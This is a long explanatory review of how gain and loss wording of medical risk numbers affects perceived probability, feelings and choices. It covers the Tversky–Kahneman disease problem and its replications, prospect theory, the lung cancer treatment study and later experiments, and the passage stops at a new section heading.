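# Gain and loss framing of medical risk numbers: effects on perception, feeling and choice

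## What are gain and loss frames, and what can they change?

In the psychology of judgement, framing means choosing one description over another for the same facts. A framing effect occurs when that choice changes what people think or decide. Framing is often possible in medicine because most medical risks have a good outcome and a bad one, and whoever explains the risk can give the number for either.

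If 10 of every 100 patients die within a month of an operation, a surgeon can tell a patient that the risk of death in that month is 10% or that the chance of survival is 90%. Every patient either dies within the month or survives it, so the two chances add up to 100%, and a patient who knows one can subtract it from 100% to get the other.

A gain frame states a risk by its good outcome, such as "90 in 100 survive", and a loss frame states the same risk by its bad outcome, "10 in 100 die". Many researchers call these "positive" and "negative" frames. A mixed frame gives both outcomes, as in "of 100 people who have this operation, 90 survive and 10 die". The labels refer only to the wording, so "5 in 100 survive" is a gain frame even though the news is bad.

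Subtracting one number from the total gives the other only if the two outcomes cover every patient. In *Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2013) asked students to rate a drug. Some read that 70 of 100 patients taking it became better, and others read that 30 did not become better. These statements are equivalent. Saying that 30 became worse would have added information, because patients who don't get better may also stay the same.

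Researchers call the use of matching pairs like these equivalency framing. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, distinguishes it from emphasis framing, in which a speaker draws attention to different considerations, for example by presenting government aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as a public expense. Those two descriptions are not equivalent, so it would be unsurprising if they led to different opinions. Kühberger cites a count of 380 framing papers from 1997 to 2007 in which about 60% dealt with emphasis and only about 20% with equivalent wordings, so the word "framing" in a title is a poor guide to what the researchers varied.

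### Three kinds of framing

Even experiments on positive and negative wording long seemed to give contradictory results. In *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) attributed this to researchers using the word "framing" for several different manipulations that set off different mental processes. They sorted the experiments into three kinds, and later reviewers have kept this classification.

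Attribute framing describes one feature of one thing positively or negatively. For example, an operation can be described by its survival rate or its death rate, and a leaflet can give the percentage of patients who get a side effect or the percentage who do not. The reader usually has to rate how good the drug is or how acceptable the operation is, and need not choose between options.

Risky-choice framing words a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble in terms of gains or of losses. Peng and colleagues used a hospital with 600 critically ill patients and two rescue programmes. In the gain version, programme A saves 200 patients, while programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the loss version, 400 patients die under programme A, while programme B has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. The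 two versions describe the same outcomes. Both programmes save 200 patients on average, so the programmes differ only in risk. Studies of this kind test whether the wording moves people towards the safe option or the gamble. The scenario adapts the disease problem with which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began this line of research in 1981.

Goal framing encourages an action by describing either the benefits of taking it or the harms of not taking it. Cochrane's *Framing of the health information message in either negative or positive words*, a systematic review, gives the example of telling people that they will live longer if they have a cancer screening test, or that their lives will be shorter if they don't. Researchers studying goal framing want to know whether the message persuades people to act.

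This third kind is the easiest to misread, because a gain frame may mention a bad outcome. "If you take this tablet, you are less likely to have a stroke" is a gain frame because it describes the benefit of acting. Kühberger points out that such messages can vary both whether the person acts and whether the consequence is desirable. The gain and loss versions are also often not strictly equivalent. Peng and colleagues had a doctor tell a bacon lover either that cholesterol would fall considerably if the patient stopped eating bacon, or that it would rise considerably if the patient continued. Both could be true of the same person, but neither follows from the other. If someone's cholesterol would hold steady with bacon and fall considerably without it, only the first statement is true.

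The three kinds of framing also have different typical outcomes. Sher and McKenzie's encyclopedia entry, *Framing Effects*, reports that in attribute framing people usually rate a thing more highly when they read the positive description. It reports that the opposite happens most often in goal framing, where describing the harms of not acting persuades people more than describing the benefits of acting, though later meta-analyses have cast doubt on this. A reviewer who pooled the two could report that negative wording both puts people off and persuades them or, if the effects cancelled out, that wording has no effect. Risky-choice framing can't be compared in this way, because it concerns a preference between two options that share the same wording.

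Some direct evidence supports treating the kinds of framing separately. Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2002), in *A New Look at Framing Effects*, gave 102 people all three kinds of task in both frames, in two sessions a week apart. They found no significant connection between a person's responses to one kind and to another. The sample is too small to rule out a weak connection, but the finding counts against a single trait of being easily swayed by wording.

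Some well-known experiments are hard to classify. In a 1982 study of lung cancer by McNeil and colleagues, people chose between surgery and radiation therapy after reading either survival or death figures. The wording resembles attribute framing and the task resembles risky choice, but the two treatments have different average results. Peng and colleagues class this design as risky choice with unequal options, while Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, stress that its pattern of choices is the opposite of that in the disease problem. Averaging its results with those of ordinary risky-choice experiments would therefore combine effects that point in different directions. Readers of any framing study first need to know whether people rated one thing, chose between a safe option and a gamble, or read an appeal to act.

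### Four things a frame might change

The other half of the classification concerns what the researchers measured. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reviewed 161 articles on how people respond to a single health probability and kept several outcomes apart. Four of them matter for framing:

- Perceived probability is how large a person judges a chance to be, for instance on a scale from 1 to 10.
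- Probability feeling is the worry, concern or other emotion that a person reports about a stated chance.
- Behavioural intention is what a person says they would choose or do.
- Behaviour is what the person does, whether the researchers observe it or the person reports it afterwards.

A patient's perception of a risk, feelings about it, stated choice and actual choice can differ. Someone who hears that 10 in 100 die may judge the chance to be small, lie awake worrying about it, tell a researcher that they would accept the operation, and then cancel the appointment. A frame might therefore change one of the four without changing the others.

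The literature often blurs perception and feeling because it uses "risk perception" for both, partly because the term's meaning has widened over time. *Analysis of the components of cancer risk perception* (Riedinger, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) describes how psychologists first measured risk perception mainly as judged likelihood, then added emotions such as worry and fear as evidence grew that feelings matter to decisions, and later added a gut sense of being vulnerable. The word "risk" is also ambiguous. In epidemiology it means the probability of an event, but in environmental science it means the hazard multiplied by its probability, which is why Ancker and colleagues write "probability" throughout.

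How likely people think they are to get an illness is related to how much they fear it, but one measure can't safely substitute for the other. In *When does risk perception predict protection motivation for health threats?*, Ferrer, Klein and colleagues (2018) asked people to rate how likely they were to get each of 32 conditions, from head lice to a serious heart attack, and, separately, how fearful they were of getting it. They give the example of brain tumours, which many people fear even though they know their chance of getting one is tiny. In a pilot study with 116 participants, the correlation between the two sorts of rating ranged from 0.22 to 0.54, depending on the illness and the occasion, where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together in exact proportion.

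The word "concern" is especially ambiguous, because "how concerned are you?" can sound like a request for an estimate. The 18-question instrument that Riedinger and colleagues used groups its question about concern with those about gut feelings, but in their British sample the answers to it correlated at above 0.8 with answers about worry, fear and nervousness. Ancker and colleagues also count concern as a feeling. When a paper reports that a loss frame "raised risk perception", readers can tell only from the wording of its question whether people thought the danger was larger or felt worse about it.

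The gap between intention and behaviour is just as important. In an online trial with 1,018 adults, Riedinger and colleagues gave most participants a personal estimate of their cancer risk. Worry and reflection on one's own lifestyle were associated with stronger intentions to prevent cancer, but no measure of risk perception was associated with a reported change in behaviour over three months. The trial did not compare gain and loss frames, but its results are a reason not to treat a stated choice as a prediction of what a patient will do.

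### Other ways to rewrite a risk

Writers can change the format of a medical number without changing its frame, for example by replacing an absolute difference with a relative one. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a risk that rises from 3% to 4.5%. A leaflet can call this an increase of 1.5 percentage points or an increase of 50%. Both versions describe the bad outcome, so both are loss frames.

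Benda and colleagues say that these formats all express the same information, which is true if the reader also has the starting figure. The relative figure alone doesn't show how large the risk is, since a 50% increase could be from 30% to 45% or from 2 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. With gain and loss frames, the reader can work out either number from the other.

Switching from "1 in 10" to "10%" changes the notation but not the gain or loss frame, because both give the same proportion of the same outcome. *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025) uses "1 in 100" and "1%" to show why a review has to record format, task and outcome separately. The review it describes, to which the papers by Ancker and by Benda also belong, treats gain and loss wording as a comparison separate from number formats, graphics and verbal labels such as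 "rare".

Distinguishing the frame from the notation is useful when an experiment changes both. Suppose one group reads "1 in 10 patients die" and another reads "90% of patients survive". If the groups respond differently, the cause could be the outcome named, the notation or both. Comparing "10 in 100 die" with "90 in 100 survive" would test the frame alone.

### How the experiments work

Most of the evidence comes from randomised experiments using vignettes, which are short descriptions of a situation. In the simplest design, researchers write two versions that differ only in the frame, randomly assign each participant to read one, and ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups similar on average in age, health and fear of hospitals, so a difference in their answers that is too large to be due to chance can be attributed to the wording.

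The readers are often healthy people who imagine themselves as the patient. *What is in the toolkit (and what are the tools)?*, a guide to research on doctor–patient communication, calls them analogue patients. The standard objection is that people may respond differently to an imagined illness than to a real one. Sheringham, Kuhn and Burt (2021), in *The use of experimental vignette studies to identify drivers of variations*, answer it partly with studies in which clinicians' choices on paper matched their stated intentions and behaviour better than medical records did. Those studies tested professionals on their daily work, so they are weaker evidence about a student imagining lung cancer. Vignettes can measure perceived probability, reported feeling and intention, but rarely behaviour.

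To compare results from different scales, researchers use the effect size d, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average, and "pooled" means that it combines the spread of both groups. Suppose that readers of a loss frame rate their worry at 4.6 on a seven-point scale, readers of a gain frame rate theirs at 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1.5. Then d is 0.6 / 1.5, or 0.4. By the usual convention, from the statistician Jacob Cohen, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The groups still overlap heavily at a d of 0.4. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the loss frame would be more worried than a randomly chosen reader of the gain frame about 61 times in 100, against 50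 if the frame made no difference. Cochrane reports standardised mean differences, which work the same way. A minus sign before one shows only which group's average the researchers subtracted from the other.

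## What did Tversky and Kahneman find, and how did it reach medicine?

Most later work on framing builds on a classroom questionnaire about an epidemic. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave it to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia, and reported the results in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. The students had to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, treat the scientific estimates as exact, and choose between two programmes for fighting the disease.

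One group of 152 students read a gain version:

- Programme A: "200 people will be saved."
- Programme B: a one-third probability of saving all 600 people and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody.

In this group 72% chose A, the sure option. A second group of 155 read the same story with the programmes in a loss version:

- Programme C: "400 people will die."
- Programme D: a one-third probability that nobody will die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 will.

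Here only 22% chose the sure option, C, and 78% chose the gamble.

As in the hospital problem that Peng and colleagues adapted from this one, A and C are the same programme, B and D are the same gamble, and every option saves 200 people on average. A person can reasonably choose the sure programme to avoid gambling with lives, or the gamble for a chance of saving everybody, but should make the same choice in both versions.

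Each student saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But 72% chose the sure programme when its outcome was described as lives saved, and only 22% did when it was described as deaths. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen the sure programme under the first wording and the gamble under the second. Tversky and Kahneman report the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

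### Description invariance

These answers break description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of the same options must lead to the same choice. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) lists it among four principles that support expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. In that theory, a person assigns a value, or utility, to each possible outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total.

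The other three principles are cancellation, transitivity and dominance. Cancellation means ignoring any circumstance in which both options have the same outcome. Transitivity means that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Dominance means taking an option that is better in one circumstance and at least as good in all the others. Economists had already built theories without cancellation, and some had dropped transitivity. Nobody had given up invariance, and most economists had never stated it as an assumption. A conventional model represents an option as a list of outcomes with their probabilities, so programmes A and C have identical lists and the difference in wording is not recorded.

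Tversky and Kahneman compare the principle to judging the heights of two mountains. A different viewpoint may change which peak looks taller, but a careful observer would not conclude that the mountains had changed. People make this correction automatically in much of what they see, so a white circle viewed at an angle in dim light still looks round and white. A reader could similarly convert every death rate into a survival rate before deciding, but the 1981 results suggest that people mostly don't, and choose from the description they are given.

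They also gave a case in which choosing this way costs money. They asked 150 people to make two choices together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of these people, 73% took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 other people the two combinations already added up, all 86 chose the better one.

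The disease problem has no such better answer, so the reversal is a mistake only if the two versions are equivalent. Some psychologists argue that readers infer different things from the two wordings, which would mean the versions are not equivalent for those readers.

### How well the disease problem replicates

Later researchers have repeated the disease problem more often than any other framing task, and the effect has held up at a smaller size. In the Many Labs project, research teams jointly repeated 13 well-known psychology experiments, and they gave the disease problem to 6,344 people in 36 samples from ten countries. The effect size d was about 0.6, roughly half the d of about 1.2 calculated from the 1981 percentages. That is still large in practical terms. If opinion were otherwise evenly split, a d of 0.6 would mean about 63% choosing the sure programme in the gain frame and 37%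 in the loss frame.

*Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest test, which used answers that 88,181 people in 47 countries gave to an online survey between the end of March and the end of May 2020. Participants imagined the disease threatening their own country, and the researchers dropped the 1981 version's description of it as "Asian". They found a d of 0.69, compared with 0.60 when they analysed the Many Labs data in the same way. They also cite meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, with estimates close to the Many Labs figure.

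The difference between 0.60 and 0.69 is weak evidence that the pandemic made people more sensitive to wording. Rachev and colleagues recruited through social media, and almost three-quarters of their participants were women. The effect was larger than in Many Labs among women, but not among men. Within the survey, people who reported more stress or more concern about the coronavirus reacted a little more strongly to the frame, but both associations were very small compared with the effect of the frame itself.

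Two other results from the survey matter more for medicine. The framing effect varied considerably between countries, so a single pooled figure hides real differences. And although framing reliably changes answers to the disease problem, neither people's choice of programme nor how strongly the frame affected it was related to how far they said they had done everything they could to limit the spread of the virus.

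Recent estimates may be slightly low, because the problem now appears in popular books, and the 6,946 survey participants who recognised it showed a smaller effect than those who didn't. Age seems to matter less. In Woodhead's (2006) master's thesis, *Debiasing the Framing Effect in Younger and Older Adults' Medical Decision Making*, groups of adults averaging about 24 and 69 years old both avoided risk in the gain frame and sought it in the loss frame.

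### How prospect theory explains the reversal

Kahneman and Tversky had published their explanation, prospect theory, in 1979. It divides a choice into two stages. First, the person forms a picture of the options, and the wording influences that picture. Then the person evaluates the options as pictured and chooses the one with the higher value.

People experience an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. The wording "200 people will be saved" encourages readers to start from the 600 expected deaths and see every survivor as a gain, while "400 people will die" encourages them to start from a world in which nobody has died yet and see every death as a loss.

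The value function then turns each gain or loss into a subjective value. It gets flatter further from the reference point in both directions, so the difference between gaining $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between gaining $110 and $120. It is also steeper for losses than for gains. This property, called loss aversion, is why most people turn down an even bet to win or lose the same sum.

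The flattening is enough to produce the reversal. Saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-third chance of saving 600 is less appealing than saving 200 for certain. In the loss version, 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths feels less bad than 400 certain deaths.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, later estimated the curve from the choices of 25 graduate students, who compared gambles with sure amounts of money over three one-hour sessions. The typical student's value function was

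v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

An exponent of 1 would give a straight line, so 0.88 gives a gentle curve. The 2.25 means that a loss counts a little more than twice as much as an equal gain.

In the gain version, with these numbers and the probabilities taken at face value, saving 200 people for certain has a value of 200^0.88, or 105.9. Saving 600 has a value of 278.5, so a one-third chance of saving them has a value of 92.8, less than the sure programme's 105.9.

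In the loss version, 400 certain deaths have a value of −2.25 × 400^0.88, or −438.5. The value of 600 deaths is −626.5, and a two-thirds chance of them has a value of −417.7, so the gamble is now the less bad option.

The 2.25 doesn't affect either choice. It multiplies both options in the loss version and neither in the gain version, so any other positive number would leave the ranking unchanged. In prospect theory, the reversal comes from the curvature and would occur even if losses and gains counted equally. The common explanation of the disease problem, that losses hurt more than gains please, therefore relies on the wrong part of the theory.

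The simplified calculation also predicts a rather feeble effect in the loss version, where the two options differ by only 5%, although students moved to the gamble there in slightly larger numbers than they moved to the sure option in the gain version. Part of the gap comes from leaving out the theory's treatment of probability. In prospect theory people don't multiply values by probabilities but by decision weights, which are too high for small probabilities and too low for moderate and large ones. The 1992 formula for the weight is

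w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ (gamma) was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A one-third chance of a gain then gets a weight of 0.336, almost exactly its probability. A two-thirds chance of a loss gets a weight of only 0.564, as if the disaster were considerably less likely than stated.

| Version | Sure programme | Gamble, plain probabilities | Gamble, weighted probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
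| Gain (lives saved) | 105.9 | 92.8 | 93.6 |
| Loss (deaths) | −438.5 | −417.7 | −353.1 |

The weights barely change the gain version and make the gamble much more attractive in the loss version. This brings the theory closer to the data but doesn't test the theory. The students in the 1992 study made choices about money, and people may not value lives along the same curve. The numbers describe a typical chooser, so they can't explain why about a quarter of students in each version chose the less popular option. Tversky and Kahneman called the theory approximate and incomplete.

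### From epidemics to patients

Tversky and Kahneman used medical examples from the start. Their 1981 article mentions an unpublished study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein of an imaginary vaccine that cuts the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine less attractive when it was described as working in half of all cases than when it was described as giving full protection against one of two equally likely virus strains with identical symptoms. Both descriptions offer the same overall protection, but the second includes certain protection against one strain, and according to prospect theory people give certainty extra weight.

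Tversky and three medical researchers went beyond the vaccine question to study how people choose treatment for a serious illness. McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 outpatients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy.

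The respondents saw figures for 100 people having each treatment. Some read how many were alive at each point and others how many had died:

| Point in time | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| One year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| Five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Surgery kills some patients immediately, and more patients are alive after radiation both at the end of treatment and a year later. By five years, though, radiation has 12 fewer survivors per 100 patients than surgery. A patient who most wants to be alive next summer could sensibly choose radiation, while one who most wants to see a child grow up could sensibly choose surgery.

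Besides changing the frame, the researchers named the treatments for only some respondents. They also gave some respondents cumulative probabilities, as in the table, and others the average life expectancy after each treatment. More people chose surgery when the researchers named the treatments, when they gave life expectancy, and when they described the outcome as the chance of living. All three effects appeared among patients, students and physicians.

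Published accounts disagree about the size of the framing effect. Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1986 that 18% of respondents chose radiation in the survival frame and 44% in the mortality frame. Woodhead gives 25% and 42%, and Macchi and Zulato give the matching figures for surgery, 75% and 58%. The smaller difference, about 17 percentage points, probably covers all versions of the experiment, while the larger one, about 26 points, probably comes from the single version that is usually quoted. The 1986 article presents its figures with a problem that names the treatments and uses cumulative probabilities, and the groups it counts add up to only about half of the 1,153 respondents.

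Tversky and Kahneman report that the framing effect was no smaller among experienced physicians, or among business students with statistical training, than among clinic patients, which makes it hard to blame the effect on difficulty with percentages. *Puzzle*, a short teaching item about the study from a statistics education site, reports that 84% of the physicians chose surgery after reading about 90% survival in the first month, compared with 50% after reading about 10% mortality. The physicians were answering as if they were patients, so the result doesn't show what they would recommend to a real one.

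### Why the pattern runs the other way

The gain frame made people cautious in the disease problem, but in the lung cancer problem it made them more willing to accept an operation that kills 10 in 100 patients. Reviewers call this a "reverse pattern", and at first sight it looks like evidence against prospect theory.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that the immediate danger looks bigger when it is described in deaths than in survivors. Radiation removes the risk of dying during treatment, which lowers mortality from 10% to 0%, or raises survival from 90% to 100%. The change in survival seems smaller because the value function is steepest near the reference point. Zero and ten deaths both lie on the steep part of the curve, while 90 and 100 survivors lie far out on the flatter part.

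The 0.88 curve gives a rough idea of how the frame changes the comparison. In the survival frame, radiation's lead at the end of treatment (100 against 90) is worth 5.1 units, and surgery's lead at five years (34 against 22) is worth 7.1. In the mortality frame, radiation's early lead (0 deaths against 10) is worth 7.6 units and surgery's later lead (66 deaths against 78) is worth 6.3, before multiplying both by 2.25. So surgery's advantage is larger when the figures count survivors, and radiation's is larger when they count deaths. This calculation takes each point in time separately and uses a curve fitted to money, so only the direction matters, and it agrees with what McNeil and colleagues found.

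The flattening curve can therefore produce both results. In the disease problem it reduces the appeal of a big gain that might not come, which favours the sure programme. In the lung cancer problem it makes the immediate danger of surgery seem smaller when the results are given as survival rates. The word "risky" is also confusing here, because surgery is the riskier treatment during the first weeks, but more patients die under radiation over five years. Someone who chose surgery to improve their chance of living five years might not expect a psychologist to call that choice risk-seeking.

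### Did the respondents add up the deaths?

Macchi and Zulato suspected a simpler cause. The mortality version of the problem gives running totals: 10 die during treatment, 32 by one year and 66 by five years. The 32 already includes the 10. In ordinary conversation, though, people expect each new number to add something, and a reader who expects this here will add the three figures and get 108 deaths among 100 surgical patients. For radiation the sum is 101. Surgery then looks deadlier in the long run, although it is actually less deadly. The survival version doesn't lead to this error, because nobody would add 90 survivors to 68 survivors.

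They first repeated the original problem with 150 students in Milan, a third each from medicine, statistics and other subjects. In the survival frame, 81% chose surgery, compared with 20% in the mortality frame. The effect appeared in all three groups. When the researchers asked for reasons, they found that several students in the mortality frame had added up the death figures. One got 108 for surgery, remarked that this couldn't be right with 100 patients, and chose radiation.

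A second study, with 180 students, compared the original wording, which gave running totals, with one that gave only the new deaths in each period ("22 more", "34 more"). With running totals, 64% chose surgery in the survival frame and 22% in the mortality frame. With new deaths only, the figures were 73% and 71%, so the framing effect disappeared.

The third study, conducted online with 430 people, used only mortality figures. Surgery was the choice of 17% of those who read running totals of deaths, 69% of those who read the new deaths in each period, and 59% of those who read a third wording that spelled out each interval ("between treatment and 1 year"). More than half of the people given running totals said the numbers were wrong, compared with about one in nine for each of the other wordings. Of the 117 people who chose radiation after reading running totals, 45% justified their choice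 by its long-term results, which are its weak point.

These results make it hard to treat the lung cancer problem as a clean test of gain and loss wording. A reader who misreads one version and understands the other takes in different information from each, so description invariance doesn't apply. The results also count against Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, because the revised mortality version still contrasts 10 immediate deaths with none, which on their account should have pushed people towards radiation.

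The evidence may not support Macchi and Zulato's view that the 1982 effect came mainly from the misleading format. Only 45 students read each version in their second study, so the 2-point difference has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, wide enough to include the 17-point effect in the original pooled results. The new wording also did more than make the numbers clearer. It highlights 55 further deaths under radiation between the first and fifth years, against 34 under surgery. That gap of 21 is larger than the difference of 12 in total deaths by five years. The emphasis on radiation's later deaths could have moved readers of the mortality version towards surgery and hidden a remaining framing effect. Macchi and Zulato's first study also found a 61-point effect, far larger than the 1982 one, so misreading may have been more common among their students than among McNeil's respondents.

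Earlier replications are also mixed. In a 1987 dissertation, Tengs found a framing effect with running totals but none with separate intervals, as Macchi and Zulato would expect. In 2008, Almashat and colleagues found one with intervals. So did Woodhead, in both younger and older adults, although the older adults who answered in the ordinary way showed no framing effect with running totals, the format that is supposed to mislead. In a 2001 study that Woodhead describes, McKee gave every participant both the survival and the mortality wording, and people still chose surgery more often when they read about survival. A physician's recommendation didn't remove the effect. If adding up the deaths fully explained the effect, the interval wording should have removed it every time.

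## Does the frame change how large a medical risk seems?

The lung cancer experiments recorded people's choices. Those who chose radiation may have done so because the danger of surgery seemed larger or because it bothered them more. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to ask people how large the danger seems.

The Making Numbers Meaningful review, which includes the work of Ancker and colleagues on single probabilities, is the widest collection of experiments that gave patients or other lay readers the same health numbers in two or more formats. The reviewers searched seven databases and the contents pages of four journals, and found 316 articles on health probabilities published through 2020.

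### How the reviewers graded the evidence

The reviewers counted findings, each of which compares two formats on one outcome, so a single study can produce several. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker give the example of a study that compares percentages, bar charts and icon arrays (grids of small symbols, some coloured in) on three outcomes. The three formats form three pairs, and comparing each pair on three outcomes gives nine findings.

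A panel of experts scored the credibility of each finding from 1 to 10. They considered the sample size, the statistics, the size of the effect, whether the versions were comparable, whether the question measured what it should, and the study's risk of bias. A score of 7 or more meant high credibility and 4.5 to 6.5 meant moderate. Findings that scored 4 or less did not count towards the conclusions. The panel then graded each group of findings on the same question:

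| Grade | What the group of findings must contain |
|---|---|
| Strong | Two or more findings that agree, all of high credibility or a mix of high and moderate |
| Moderate | Two or more findings of moderate credibility that agree, or two or more of moderate to high credibility where some show an effect and others show none |
| Weak | Two or more findings of moderate credibility where some show an effect and others show none, or a single finding of high credibility |
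| Insufficient | Only low-credibility findings, a single moderate one, or significant effects in opposite directions |

These grades reflect confidence in an effect's existence and direction, not its size, so a tiny effect could be graded "strong" if every good experiment detected it. The method also counts significant results instead of averaging the effects, so small experiments can make a real effect look absent. With 100 people reading each frame, an experiment would miss a true effect of d = 0.2 about seven times in ten, and the reviewers would record "no effect".

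### Good events and bad events

All eleven findings of high or moderate credibility about good events, such as a vaccine working, showed that the chance seemed larger in the gain frame. Ancker and colleagues grade this evidence as strong. They take this to mean that a 90% chance of success seems larger than the same chance stated as a 10% chance of failure.

The eleven findings are not all independent, because they come from eight articles, one of which, by Biswas and Pechmann, supplied four. Some studies also measured something slightly different from how large a chance seems. Biswas and Pechmann studied judgements of how well a product works, and Peng and colleagues asked students to rate a drug. A student might rate a drug more highly after reading about 70 recoveries without feeling that 70% is a larger number. The evidence is therefore very consistent that gain wording makes a treatment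 look more effective, but a little less direct on whether it makes the probability itself seem larger.

For bad events, such as death or a side effect, the reviewers had eight findings on perceived probability. Four, two of them highly credible, showed the danger seeming larger in the loss frame. The other four, one of them highly credible, showed no effect. The grade is moderate. (Two more findings, which concerned feelings, showed no effect either.)

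Four of the eight findings showed a significant effect in the expected direction, and none went the other way. This looks more like a real effect that is modest, or that appears only under some conditions, than like no effect. If the frame made no difference, an experiment using the usual 5% threshold would find a significant effect in the expected direction only about one time in 40. Four or more such results out of eight independent experiments would occur by chance about once in 40,000 tries. Journals' preference for positive results could have inflated the count, though, and the eight findings are not fully independent. One article, by Chapman and colleagues on people who make decisions for critically ill patients, supplied one of the four significant findings and one of the other four.

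Ancker and colleagues also point out that no standard exists for how large a probability ought to seem. An experiment can show that 10% mortality seems worse than 90% survival without showing which impression is right.

### An experiment with an effect and one without

Peters, Hart and Fraenkel (2011), in *Informing Patients*, randomly assigned 298 people recruited online to one of six versions of a hypothetical case about the risks of a medicine. The versions gave the risk in a gain frame, a loss frame or both, as either a percentage or a frequency, with about 100 people for each frame. The risk seemed larger to people who read the loss frame than to those who read the gain frame, and Ancker and colleagues count this among the four positive findings.

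They also report no significant difference between percentages and frequencies in this experiment, so the effect came from the outcome named in the sentence rather than the notation. In other experiments, "10%" and "10 in 100" also seemed about equally large. However, the review found strong evidence that people see a chance as larger when it is written in the form "1 in 10", so an experimenter who compared "1 in 10 die" with "90% survive" would probably overstate the effect of the frame.

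One of the four experiments without an effect involved real patients and their own risks. *Randomised trial assessing the impact of framing of fracture risk* (Kalluru, Petrie and colleagues, 2017) recruited 200 people over 60 whose doctors had referred them for a bone density scan. Before the scan, the patients estimated their chance of breaking a bone in the next five years on a scale from 0% to 100%. Afterwards, the researchers calculated each person's risk from the scan and other risk factors, gave it to them in writing, and asked for their estimate again.

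Two of the four groups read a loss frame, for example that 20 of 100 people like them would have a fracture within five years. The other two read that 80 of 100 would not. The researchers also varied how they described the benefit of medication. Some patients read how many fractures it would prevent among 100 people, and others read the number needed to treat, meaning how many people must take the drug to prevent one fracture. These are the median estimates for any fracture:

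| Frame | Benefit of medication | Calculated risk | Patients' estimate before | Patients' estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Per 100 people | 7.9% | 25% | 14% |
| Gain | Per 100 people | 7.3% | 25% | 19% |
| Loss | Number needed to treat | 8.5% | 20% | 15% |
| Gain | Number needed to treat | 7.1% | 15% | 10% |

The estimates fell by similar amounts in all four groups, and the differences were well within what chance would produce. One of the two gain groups ended with the lowest estimates and the other with the highest, so the results don't suggest that the gain frame made the risk seem smaller.

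The two experiments probably disagree because Kalluru and colleagues hardly varied the frame. Every patient first read their "estimated risk" of fracture as a percentage, which is a loss frame. Everyone also saw icon arrays of the risk, and an array of the whole group shows both the people who break a bone and those who don't. The "gain" groups therefore saw both frames, so the trial in effect compared a loss frame with a mixed frame. Sample size doesn't explain the disagreement, since each experiment had roughly 100 people per frame.

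The patients had also written down an estimate of their own risk before they read anything, and many stayed close to it. After reading their calculated risk, patients in every group still put their risk well above the calculator's figure. Kalluru and colleagues suggest that the patients either didn't understand the numbers or didn't believe them. A person reading about an imaginary medicine has no earlier belief of this kind, so the wording can affect their impression more.

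Asking patients for a percentage may also be a poor way to measure their impression of a risk. Before the scan, the median patient estimated a 20% risk of fracture, which would count as high under most osteoporosis guidelines, yet 61% described their risk as low or very low. After reading the text, 76% and 80% of the gain groups described it that way, compared with 65% and 74% of the loss groups. A framing effect would produce a difference in this direction, but the gain groups' percentages were already slightly higher on average at the start, and the difference is too small for a trial of this size to show whether framing caused it.

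### When the number describes an improvement

Everything so far concerns a single chance, but a patient deciding about a new drug has to judge the difference between two. In that case, a gain frame can make the treatment look worse. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011) reports an experiment in which doctors and patients rated a new treatment after reading its results in different formats, each of which was compared with a fully informed version.

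The odds of a favourable rating were less than half as high with survival figures as with full information (an odds ratio of 0.45, where 1 means no difference). With death figures, the odds were about the same as with full information (0.89). When readers saw only the relative reduction in deaths, the odds were more than four times as high as with full information, a much larger distortion than either frame produced. Doctors were as susceptible as patients, which surprised the researchers.

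If a drug raises survival from 96 to 97 in 100, it cuts deaths from 4 to 3. The fall in deaths sounds like a bigger improvement because a quarter of the deaths have gone. The lung cancer problem follows the same pattern. A leaflet that gives only survival figures could therefore make an illness seem less dangerous and the drug against it less useful.

### Experiments since the review

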